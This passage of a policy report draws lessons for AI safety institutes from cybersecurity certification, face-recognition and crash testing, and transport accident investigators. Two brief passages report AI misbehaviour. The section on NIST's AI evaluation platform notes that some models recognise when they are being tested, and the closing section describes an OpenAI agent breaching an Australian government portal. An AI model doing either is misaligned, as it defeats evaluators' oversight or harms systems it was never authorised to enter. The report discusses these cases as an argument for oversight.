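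On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase before it began and started a 60-day review. The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) cites prohibitive costs, especially for small businesses, and a shortage of assessors as the reasons.

There were too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported that there were around 100 third-party assessors in May, when experts thought the programme needed thousands. A blog post by the technology vendor Infonaligy, *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*, indicates the scale of the task. The vendor has an interest in alarming its readers, and a company without a certificate may still have good security. But if about 76,600 companies need an assessment every three years, 100 assessors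 would have to complete roughly 25,500 a year, or about one each every working day.

The contract clause still binds contractors. During the pause, the Pentagon is enforcing the 110 requirements through self-assessments and some assessments by government staff. It is again relying mainly on self-assessment, whose failures led it to create the programme. McGuireWoods (2026), another law firm, reads the announcement as a sign that the Pentagon wants to keep certification but reform it. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's summary for small businesses, the Pentagon asked industry, among other things, how to make better use of "self-attestation capabilities".

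Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause and some reform. The assessors asked how anyone would now prove that contractors were following federal policy, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, conceded that this was unresolved. Davies also criticised the programme, saying that an assessment shows a company's compliance at one moment and "doesn't equal security", and that it did not address protecting the machines on a production line. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

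MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents already had the certification or were still working towards it despite the suspension. This doesn't show that NIST's expertise persuaded them, because the clause is still in their contracts and they may expect the second phase to return. The survey also comes from Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, so its contacts are probably keener on certification than the average contractor.

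### How many companies use the framework

Outside defence, data on adoption are poor. The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives each at least one lead agency. Since 2018, GAO had been asking these agencies to find out how widely companies in their sectors used the framework. In 2022 it reported that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three sectors, taken first steps in four, and done neither in the other nine. Even in the first three, they had figures only for certain organisations.

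The three sectors were defence, government facilities and water. Organisations in the first two were under an obligation, imposed by contract clauses in defence and by the 2017 order in government. In the defence sector, the agency measured use of the framework indirectly, by counting contracts that required SP 800-171 and matching that document's requirements to the framework's functions.

Follow-up notes to GAO's 2018 report *Critical Infrastructure Protection* add some of the missing information, up to February 2025. Together, the two sources show the following about the private and local organisations that were free to ignore the framework or had no general duty to use it.

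| Sector | Where the information came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Voluntary assessments by the lead agency | 146 of 264 eligible utilities had adopted it |
| Energy | Poll of 145 experts at 77 companies | 71% reported using it, most of them together with an energy-industry model |
| Information technology | Survey with 100 responses from small and medium-sized businesses | 63 used it, alone or with other standards |
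| Hospitals | Outside survey | Responding hospitals had adopted 70.7% of its contents |
| Food and agriculture | Several requests to the sector | Unknown, as companies were unwilling to share information |
| Financial services | No sector-wide data | Unknown |

The percentages are not comparable, because the hospital figure is the share of the framework's contents that hospitals had adopted, while the energy figure is the share of respondents who used the framework at all. People who answer a cybersecurity survey are also likely to be more interested in the subject than people who ignore it. The survey of technology businesses covered eight sectors, each with thousands of companies, and got no more than 40 responses from any one sector.

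Commercial surveys need at least as much caution. The research company Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations used the framework in 2015 and projected that 50% would by 2020, but the projection is not evidence of actual use. In 2018 GAO reviewed attempts by universities and a trade association to measure use, and concluded that none established the level of adoption across a whole sector.

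### The water utilities

The most encouraging figure in GAO's 2022 report is from the water sector. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the sector's lead agency, offered utilities voluntary assessments and help with a plan of action. At the first assessment, the 146 utilities that completed the process reported carrying out 38% of the activities that the EPA used to represent the framework, and after two follow-up assessments they reported 50%. The report's summary gives this increase of 12 percentage points as 32%, measured relative to the initial 38%.

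This before-and-after comparison covers what utilities did rather than what they signed, but it cannot isolate the framework's effect. The utilities also received assessments and practical help, which might have worked equally well with a different document. They had volunteered, so they were probably readier to improve than utilities that had not. The data were self-reported, and by the third round the utilities knew what the assessors would ask.

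Other events in the same period could explain some of the improvement. In 2018 Congress required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, with deadlines in 2020 and 2021. In May 2021 criminals disrupted a major American fuel pipeline with ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays. If similar utilities outside the programme had gone from 38% to 46% over that period, for example, the programme would have added only four of the 12 points. The EPA had no comparison group, so the true figure could be higher or lower than in this hypothetical example.

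The Department of Energy's results were more modest. Of 57 people in the energy sector who answered its questions about use of the framework, 12 reported improvements in basic security practices, 11 in managing risk and seven in responding to incidents. Lead agencies for 11 of the 16 sectors had not identified any improvements or taken steps to identify any. Most agencies could not tell GAO how successful the framework had been overall.

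None of these figures measures breaches, and there seems to be no good study showing that companies suffer fewer of them because they adopted the framework. The nearest evidence comes from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, which in 2023 compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. It found that companies taking certain precautions, such as locking down the settings on computers, had fewer incidents. This supports some of the framework's contents, but it doesn't show that the framework caused companies to take these precautions. Those companies may also have had fewer incidents for other reasons.

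A proper study of whether the framework works would be difficult. Companies do not report every breach, and those that get better at detecting attacks may record more of them. Large companies are more likely to adopt a framework and more attractive to criminals. A simple comparison of companies that use the framework with those that do not could therefore make it look harmful even if it worked.

### Did the framework succeed because it was voluntary?

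Supporters of the voluntary approach have a good case that it helped bring the framework into existence. Congress had just failed to pass a law, and NIST produced a usable document within a year. Companies could discuss their security at its workshops without worrying that NIST would fine them for what they said. Foreign governments, which no American order could bind, also adopted the framework, and it was translated into at least seven languages. The energy and technology surveys, though flawed, show that some companies used it voluntarily.

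The opposite claim is that the framework succeeded only where it stopped being voluntary. Officials at the US Treasury, the lead agency for finance, told GAO that financial companies were unlikely to implement the framework unless their regulators required it, even though the industry's own council had written a version for them and was asking regulators to recognise it. Representatives of eight sectors said that existing regulatory and industry requirements could hinder adoption. If companies give priority to what a regulator will check, they will be slower to act on good advice from elsewhere.

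Two of the three sectors with an answer were under an obligation, which fits this second claim, but an obligation also produces records of adoption. The Pentagon could count clauses in its contracts, whereas the Treasury has no authority to make banks say whether they use the framework. If every company in a sector used it voluntarily and told nobody, GAO's report would have no answer for that sector. Compulsion may therefore seem more effective partly because it makes adoption easier to count.

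Written requirements were not enough either. Most federal agencies were still at risk a year after a presidential order, and MORSECORP fell short even though its contract required all 110 of NIST's protections. The Pentagon concluded that compliance needed independent checks, but then found that it had too few people to do them. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water industry groups challenged it in court.

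The two claims are partly about different stages. The voluntary process probably helps explain why industry accepted the framework and why legislatures found it convenient to cite. Contract clauses and the threat of lawsuits are more plausible reasons for a reluctant company to spend money on it. The legal texts show who created each obligation and when, but not how much safer the companies became, and no study exists that could settle that question.

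For AI safety institutes, the precedent supports writing technical guidance before anyone is ready to require it, as NIST has also done with its AI Risk Management Framework. It gives less support to relying on guidance alone. The Cybersecurity Framework was flexible and spread widely, but it left almost nothing to check. Compliance with the stricter SP 800-171 could be checked, but doing so was expensive, and eleven years after NIST published that standard, the Pentagon still depends mainly on what contractors report about themselves.

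## Published test scores: face recognition and car crashes

Defence contractors could overstate their compliance with SP 800-171 because they scored themselves. For face recognition, NIST's own staff test the software and publish the scores. Two organisations outside government, one in Europe and one in the United States, crash-test cars and publish the scores in a similar way. These cases come closest to the work of AI safety institutes, which also test other people's products.

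### How NIST tests face recognition

A developer that wants a score sends NIST a compiled copy of its software, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. Entry is voluntary, free and open to developers in any country, although they must adapt their software to NIST's interface at their own expense. NIST runs every entry on the same photographs, which the developers have never seen, and publishes the error rates under the developers' names.

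A developer cannot train its software on the photographs because they are hidden. It also cannot suppress a bad score, because NIST publishes every result by name, but it can choose not to take the test. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, estimate that their 2018 test covered a substantial majority of the industry, but note that a number of companies claiming to do face recognition did not enter. Buyers could not tell whether those companies had something to hide, as with the untested firms in the disclosure model.

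The 2018 test measured how well software could find a person in a large database of photographs, mostly police mugshots. NIST tested 127 algorithms from between 39 and 45 developers (its published counts differ). Developers could submit software in February and again in June, and they received technical feedback after each round.

### The fall in error rates

NIST repeated a search test from its 2014 report, for which developers had submitted software in October 2013. The database held photographs of 1.6 million people. The best algorithm from 2013, made by the Japanese company NEC, failed to rank the right person first in 4.1% of searches for people who were in the database. The best one in June 2018, made by Microsoft, failed in 0.23%.

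The gain was smaller for users who also needed to avoid false matches. An office that checks thousands of driving licence applications a day cannot have staff review a list of lookalikes for each one, so it sets the software to report only strong matches. At a setting that allowed a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database, the lowest miss rate fell from 9.7% to 1.6%. With 12 million people in the database, even the best algorithm had a miss rate above 10% at that setting. The weakest algorithms had error rates above 50% in some scenarios.

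Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to deep convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning that replaced the industry's older methods in those years. NIST was already testing the industry before then, and between 2010 and 2013 NEC reduced its misses by about 30%, while the other active developers reduced theirs by around 10%. Progress was slow under much the same kind of test until the new technique arrived, so it is hard to credit the tests with most of the later improvement.

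The tests may still have helped to spread the technique and direct its use. By 2018, at least 28 developers had software that beat the best of 2013, and any company still using the older methods could see how far behind it was. NIST also set a harder and more practical task than the benchmark most academic researchers were using, in which software compared pairs of photographs and was allowed many false matches. Grother and colleagues say that NIST's evaluations fostered progress, but they do not estimate how much, and they are judging their own programme.

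### Differences between groups, and who used the scores

An average score can hide large differences in accuracy between groups of people. After public criticism that face recognition was less accurate for some groups, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

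When the software compared two good-quality photographs, as in a passport check, false matches were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European faces, though some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. In searches of an FBI mugshot database, NIST reported more false matches for African American women, which could lead to false accusations.

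However, some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between groups. This made it harder for developers to defend a large gap as unavoidable, and gave buyers a reason to ask for better algorithms. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents companies in the industry, used the same result to dispute claims that the technology is inherently biased. The 2019 study measured algorithms at one point in time, so it can't show whether developers narrowed the gaps afterwards.

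There is less evidence about who used the scores when buying software. NIST advised users to check whether their installed software was older than the prototypes it had tested. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) carried stronger advice that organisations should consider reopening their contracts to competition. The Security Industry Association said that key US government programmes were using the most accurate technologies. That is plausible, but the association has an interest in reassuring the public, and an agency may choose an accurate product for reasons other than its score. Records of the contracts that suppliers won and lost after each round of tests would be better evidence.

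A buyer also can't assume that a system will perform as well as it did in NIST's test. Developers submit prototypes, which may differ from the product on sale, and a police force may have worse cameras than the office that took NIST's photographs. Grother and colleagues therefore recommend that owners measure their own system on their own images.

### Crash ratings and the carmakers' resistance

Car safety ratings have a clearer link to buyers. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, gives cars up to five stars. It describes itself as neither a government agency nor part of the car industry. European governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies back and fund it, according to What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?* Carmakers do not have to take part, but Euro NCAP rates around 90% of models.

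The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American non-profit funded entirely by car insurers, which have a financial interest in safer cars because they pay claims when people are hurt. IIHS has rated cars since 1995 as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Neither organisation has regulatory powers, but IIHS can buy a car from a dealer, so a manufacturer cannot prevent a test by refusing to cooperate. An AI safety institute cannot get a model this way before its release.

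Euro NCAP published its first results on 4 February 1997. The Rover 100, a small car whose basic design dated from 1980, was one of the worst performers. Rover soon withdrew it from sale because the results had put off so many buyers, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*. Given the car's age, Rover would probably have stopped selling it before long anyway.

Leading carmakers attacked the tests as so severe that no car could earn four stars. Five months later the Volvo S40 did, as Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* recounts. It was the only one of 13 family cars to earn four stars, according to Euro NCAP's result sheet (1997). The S40 disproved the carmakers' claim, but five months is too short a time to design a car, so its result is not evidence that the tests had changed Volvo's engineering.

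Renault is a better example of a company that changed its designs. The car magazine Evo reports that Renault was disappointed by its Laguna's three stars, made safety a priority for later models and earned four stars with the new Megane. In June 2001 a new Laguna became the first car to earn five stars. According to the European Commission, some then argued that a very small car could not be expected to earn five, until Renault's Modus did so in November 2004.

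### Ratings and deaths

A better rating is only useful if the test predicts what happens on the road. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund examined whether this was true of the side test that IIHS introduced in 2003. In that test, a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 31 miles per hour. They took 72 groups of models from 1997 to 2009, counted the drivers killed in left-side crashes from 2000 to 2009, and divided the deaths by the estimated number of drivers in such crashes.

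In cars rated good for driver protection, 92 drivers died per 100,000 left-side crashes, compared with 347 in cars rated poor. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight, Teoh and Lund estimated that the risk of death was 70% lower in the cars rated good. They counted deaths per crash because well-rated cars might also have equipment that prevents crashes, which would reduce deaths per registered car regardless of side-test performance. Counting deaths per registered car gave similar results.

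Ratings from the later small-overlap test are less strongly linked to deaths. In this test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour with only a quarter of its width. Teoh and Monfort (2023) used a similar method in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* and found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. A smaller figure is unsurprising because the study counted all frontal crashes, and nearly all the cars already did well in an older frontal test.

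IIHS employees carried out both studies, and neither adjusted for speed or seat belt use. If careful drivers prefer highly rated cars, the studies will overstate how much safer those cars are. But driving habits would have to differ a lot to account for the whole 70% difference.

These studies show that the tests measure real differences in safety, but not that the ratings caused carmakers to build safer cars. The share of tested vehicles with a good side rating rose from 17% in 2003 to 100% in 2010, but over the same years carmakers had promised to install side airbags that protect the head, and a federal rule on side impacts was coming. Teoh and Lund compared only cars that had such airbags as standard, so their result reflects other differences, particularly how well the car's body resists being crushed.

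### Strengthening only the tested side

Carmakers' reaction to the IIHS small-overlap crash test is the clearest evidence that they respond to ratings, although the reaction was too narrow. IIHS introduced the test in 2012 and ran it only on the driver's side. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

IIHS then ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. The table gives the results from IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). "Intrusion" is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

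| Model | Passenger-side rating | Comparison with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Similar structure, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked the same, but had much more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked the same, but had much more intrusion |
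| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly different, with 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly different, with 13 inches more intrusion |

The RAV4's door opened in the crash test, and in a real crash a passenger could be thrown out through an open door. The Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical even with their bumper covers removed, but IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) identifies intrusion as the main reason for the different ratings.

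If carmakers had been improving their cars for some other reason, such as better steel or a general concern for safety, they would probably have strengthened both sides. In an older IIHS test, 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. Countries that drive on the left run a similar test on their driver's side, which is the American passenger's side, so a model sold worldwide has to do well on both. When IIHS ran this older test on the passenger's side of the RAV4, it found little difference from the driver's side. The same car was lopsided in the newer test, which only IIHS ran and had been running only on the driver's side.

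IIHS was partly responsible, because it had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. This was sensible advice, since many cars carry no front passenger. The 2016 result probably means that passengers had missed out on the improvement, not that they were less safe than before 2012. But buyers could easily assume that a good rating covered both front seats. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

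IIHS could have chosen which side to hit at random, as it already did in its roof-strength tests. Manufacturers would then have had to strengthen both sides, because they wouldn't have known which one would be tested. Mays reported for Cars.com, before the 2016 results, that IIHS was considering this. Instead, IIHS added a separate passenger-side rating in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award for 2018.

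Of the first 13 midsize cars tested under the new program, ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None had a serious structural weakness. These cars were newer than the SUVs and of a different type, so comparing the two groups does not cleanly measure improvement. IIHS could not test every car itself, so it also accepted film and data from manufacturers' own tests and repeated some of those tests as a check.

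A similar gap later appeared in the back seat. Carmakers had improved airbags and seat belts to do well in the older frontal test, which had a dummy only in the driver's seat. IIHS found that carmakers had often installed these improvements only in the front. In 2022 it added a dummy the size of a small woman behind the driver.

### NIST's AI evaluation platform

On 27 July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the method of the face recognition tests to AI models. Organisations can contribute a private dataset and a task to perform on it, or submit a model for testing. The first three tasks involve analysing images to control quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that can trap single electrons), check variations in human DNA, and recognise public safety emergencies. Each task has between 641 and 10,000 trials.

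The older programmes suggest that scores influence an industry when the test is repeatable, the results identify the products and buyers can switch to a better one. AITE is strongest on repeatability, because every model is tested on the same hidden data and scored the same way, and NIST plans to publish how uncertain each score is. NIST also intends to add harder tasks as models improve. Any lasting test needs harder tasks over time, because scores stop distinguishing between products once nearly all of them do well. IIHS, for example, replaced its original side test with one that has 82% more crash energy.

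Developers can still design to the test when the data is hidden. Toyota could know which side IIHS would hit without knowing the exact result of the crash in advance. An AI developer could similarly improve its model on the few kinds of task that NIST has announced and neglect the rest. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a score on these tasks may not carry over to others. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, a difficulty that crash testers do not face.

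NIST has promised to name the organisation behind every model it scores, but at the launch it had tested only one model, which its *AITE Overview* lists as "Example Model 1". According to its road map (NIST, 2026), the first phase will accept only a very limited number of models. Entry is voluntary, and a company with a leading model has little to gain from a ranking that its competitors have not joined. The face recognition tests became useful to buyers because most of the industry took part.

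It is also unclear who would choose a model by its AITE scores. A genetics laboratory might, but most customers of AI companies have no use for the three tasks. A separate agreement from March 2026 is more promising. GSA, the agency that manages federal purchasing, and the US institute said they would develop better ways to test AI systems before federal agencies use them. If GSA rejected models with poor results, developers would have a commercial reason to improve them.

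Buyers also have to care about what the test measures. A crash rating tells people how well a car will protect them and their families. In Euro NCAP's early pedestrian protection tests, no car scored more than two points, which Global NCAP takes as a sign that manufacturers were not designing with pedestrians in mind. Euro NCAP expects a similar problem with lorries, because freight companies with narrow margins will almost certainly put operational needs first.

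Like pedestrians hit by a car, most people harmed by a cyberattack or a biological weapon would not have chosen the AI model that helped the attacker. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes AITE as focused on safety analysis, but NIST presents it as a way to measure performance, and none of the first three tasks tests whether a model could help someone do harm. Euro NCAP addressed a similar gap in its car ratings by including pedestrian protection in the overall star rating from 2009, so a manufacturer could no longer earn five stars by protecting only the people inside.

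## Counting recommendations: accident investigators in transport and chemicals

Unlike crash testers, accident investigators usually start work after a product has failed. But American investigators can legally require companies to hand over evidence, which IIHS and Euro NCAP cannot do. The NTSB also tracks what happens to each of its recommendations and publishes a success rate, a rare attempt by an agency without regulatory powers to measure its own influence.

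### How an NTSB investigation works

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Airlines cannot decline to take part. The president nominates the five Board members and the Senate confirms them. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress separated the Board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because it thought investigators had to be independent of every other agency.

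This independence matters when a regulator is partly to blame, because investigators employed by the regulator would find it harder to say so. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight. The Board attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to train and supervise its factory workers properly, and also faulted inspections by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing.

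Under its "party system", the NTSB invites the manufacturer, the operator and often the unions to help collect the facts, because they know the equipment best, but it bars lawyers and insurers. The parties may propose conclusions, but the NTSB writes the analysis without them. A manufacturer that helps to investigate its own product has a conflict of interest, so it matters that the NTSB can investigate without its voluntary cooperation. In June 2024, after Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the door plug investigation, the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information and said it would subpoena any records it still needed.

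Investigators cannot subpoena a record that was never made or has been erased. Boeing's workers had opened the door plug without filling in the required form, and the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the sound of the accident. After a streetcar derailed in Somerville, Massachusetts, in October 2024, the NTSB could not establish why the operator had passed a double red signal, because the streetcar had no cameras. The transit authority began installing them in April 2025.

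At the end of a major investigation, the NTSB publishes its findings and the probable cause. It addresses its non-binding recommendations to whoever is best placed to act, such as a regulator, company, union or state.

### How the NTSB scores the replies

The Secretary of Transportation must answer an NTSB recommendation to the department in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the department will carry it out in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable or reasons. Officials remain free to refuse, but they have to defend a refusal in public. Private companies have no duty to reply, although the NTSB asks them to.

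NTSB staff assess each reply, and the Board members approve its classification. While a recommendation is open, the Board rates the response as acceptable or unacceptable. It closes the recommendation as acceptable if the recipient did what the Board asked, did more, or met the same aim in another way, and as unacceptable if the recipient refused, fell short or never replied. Closing a recommendation "usually takes several years", according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page.

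Between 1967 and the end of 2025, the NTSB issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed more than 13,000. It reports that recipients carried out the recommended action in 82% of the closed cases. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, or 90% acceptable.

### What the acceptance rate leaves out

The rate leaves out open recommendations, including those a regulator has resisted for years. The table gives the 2025 figures for three regulators and for the whole group of agencies they belong to.

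| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| All Department of Transportation agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The railroad regulator's acceptance rate for 2025 was therefore 100%, even though it had 38 open recommendations that it had not answered to the Board's satisfaction. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's analysis, which found that the same regulator had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations. For the whole group, the 2025 rate was 84%. If the NTSB had closed all 197 resisted recommendations as unacceptable that year, the rate would have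 been 15%. That figure is too harsh, because the 197 had built up over many years, but it indicates how much the rate depends on when the Board closes resisted recommendations.

The long-run rate is also very stable. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* put it at almost 82% when the NTSB had issued about 12,100 recommendations. The total includes 13,000 closed cases, so even if recipients had rejected every recommendation the NTSB closed in 2025, the rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

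A count of adopted recommendations gives easy ones the same weight as hard ones. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in Washington State in 2022, the NTSB asked the aircraft's manufacturer to change its maintenance manual and to warn operators about unapproved seals. The manufacturer did both, and these sensible, cheap changes may well prevent another crash. The NTSB also asked the pipeline regulator to issue a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator did so in March 2025, and the NTSB lists the recommendation among those adopted, whether or not any pipeline company has changed its practices.

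This may help explain why recipients outside the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard did better in 2025, with 77 acceptable closures and five unacceptable ones (94% acceptable). To follow many of these recommendations, a company has to rewrite a manual or a training course, whereas a regulator often has to write a rule that costs a whole industry money. Companies may also worry about lawsuits. Courts cannot admit the Board's report as evidence in a claim for damages, but they can admit the investigators' factual findings, and a company that ignored a known fault is in a weak position.

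An accepted recommendation may also describe something the regulator was already doing. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA restricted helicopter flights there within days. In March the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The NTSB probably helped to make the existing restriction permanent.

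The rate also leaves out some of the NTSB's influence. In 2025 the NTSB counted 356 "safety actions", improvements that followed from its work without a formal recommendation. For example, after a light rail vehicle overran the end of the line in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator cut approach speeds at end-of-line stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour while the investigation was still open. The rate can therefore understate the NTSB's influence on cheap fixes as well as overstate its influence on expensive ones.

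### Positive train control

The best-known of the expensive recommendations is for positive train control, a system that brakes a train automatically if the driver is about to pass a red signal, go too fast or enter a section where people are working. In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. In 1970 the NTSB asked the railroad regulator to study some form of automatic control. It repeated the advice after later crashes, and in 1990 included automatic train control in its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements.

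Amtrak and a few other railways installed or tested versions on particular lines, but most of the network did not have it. The main objection was cost. When the regulator finally had to write a rule, it estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as the accidents it would prevent.

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train driver who had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Thirty-four days later President Bush signed a law that required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. Congress later extended the deadline, and the railways finished the work in December 2020, fifty years after the first recommendation. By the NTSB's count, the system could have prevented 154 accidents that have killed more than 300 people since 1969.

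The NTSB deserves some of the credit for the law. Both chambers of Congress had already passed rail safety bills dealing with positive train control before the Chatsworth crash. The crash probably made the requirement stricter and quicker to pass. But the NTSB had good evidence and repeated its advice constantly for 38 years without persuading most railways to pay for the system. This is what one would expect if companies mostly refuse costly advice that no customer, court or regulator supports.

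The refusals may have been reasonable. If the regulator's estimate was roughly right, the same money might have saved more lives elsewhere on the railways. An acceptance rate counts every refusal as a failure, even when the advice was poor value.

Congress has been slow again since the Washington collision. The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026 and made 50 recommendations. In July its chair complained that safety gaps remained (Homendy 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*), and the agency was pressing Congress to reconcile rival House and Senate bills (Ryan 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). The talks were still going on in October (Roll Call 2026, *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks*).

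### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) does similar work for the chemical industry. Congress created it in 1990, and it began work in 1998. It can subpoena evidence and make recommendations, but it cannot issue citations or fines. Unlike the NTSB with air accidents, it has too few staff to investigate every serious accident. Its budget for fiscal 2026 is $14 million, while the NTSB recently requested $145 million and 445 full-time posts. The environmental and workplace safety regulators have 180 days to answer the CSB's recommendations, twice as long as the Department of Transportation has to answer the NTSB's.

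Companies have also contested the CSB's authority. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, refused to comply fully with CSB subpoenas after the 2010 explosion, arguing that the board had no jurisdiction. An appeals court ruled for the CSB in 2014.

In the early 2020s the CSB reported that it had closed more than 80% of its recommendations, which includes those closed because the recipient refused them. The NTSB's 82% is the share of closed recommendations that recipients carried out, so the two figures measure different things.

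Unlike the advice on positive train control, the CSB's advice on combustible dust did not lead to a law, even after a disaster. In 2006 the CSB reported that dust fires and explosions had killed 119 workers since 1980, and urged the workplace safety regulator to write a standard. In February 2008, seven months before Chatsworth, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. The House of Representatives passed a bill to require a standard, but the Senate did not act. The regulator began work on a rule in 2009 and dropped it from its agenda in 2017. Chatsworth is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens when a disaster follows an investigator's advice.

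The CSB's survival is less secure than the NTSB's. President Trump tried to end the CSB's funding in his first term, but Congress kept funding it. His fiscal 2026 budget again proposed to close the board, as part of a plan to "redefine the proper role of the Federal Government", according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). Congress instead approved the $14 million, as ASSP's *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026) reports. The next budget again proposed to end the board's funding. In May 2026 the board was investigating a tank rupture that had killed 11 people at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and OPB (2026), a public broadcaster, warned that the board might run out of money before it finished.

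The industry wants to keep the CSB. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, said it was lobbying the White House and Congress on the board's behalf, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. Companies can learn from an accident at a competitor's plant without suffering one themselves. They may also prefer a body that can only recommend to one that can fine them, so their support does not prove that the CSB has changed much.

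### What an AI investigator would need

Both boards have been most successful at establishing facts. They can find out why an accident happened even when a company doesn't want them to. They then depend on others to fix the problem, and aviation has an advantage here because the FAA can close a route or ground an aircraft within days. When a regulator or legislature is unwilling to act, as with combustible dust, the findings may not lead to any remedy.

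AI companies still largely investigate themselves. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes how an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and Australia's prime minister said the company told his government only on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox. European law requires companies to investigate such incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the law does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report their findings.

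In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that closely resembles the NTSB. It would have five members with five-year terms, its own engineers and the power to subpoena witnesses, but it would not assign fault or liability. It would also examine near misses, which matters because there have been few AI catastrophes so far. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

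The Cyber Safety Review Board shows why the legal basis matters. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021 to investigate major security failures. It had no subpoena power, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. Even with a statute, a new board might have to fight for its budget, as the CSB does.

The board would first need to hear about incidents. Air crashes are hard to hide, but a company may be the only one that knows its agent broke into a system. Markey's bill covers attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so the Australian breach might fall outside it. A separate House bill from July 2026 would make incident reporting mandatory and require developers to preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

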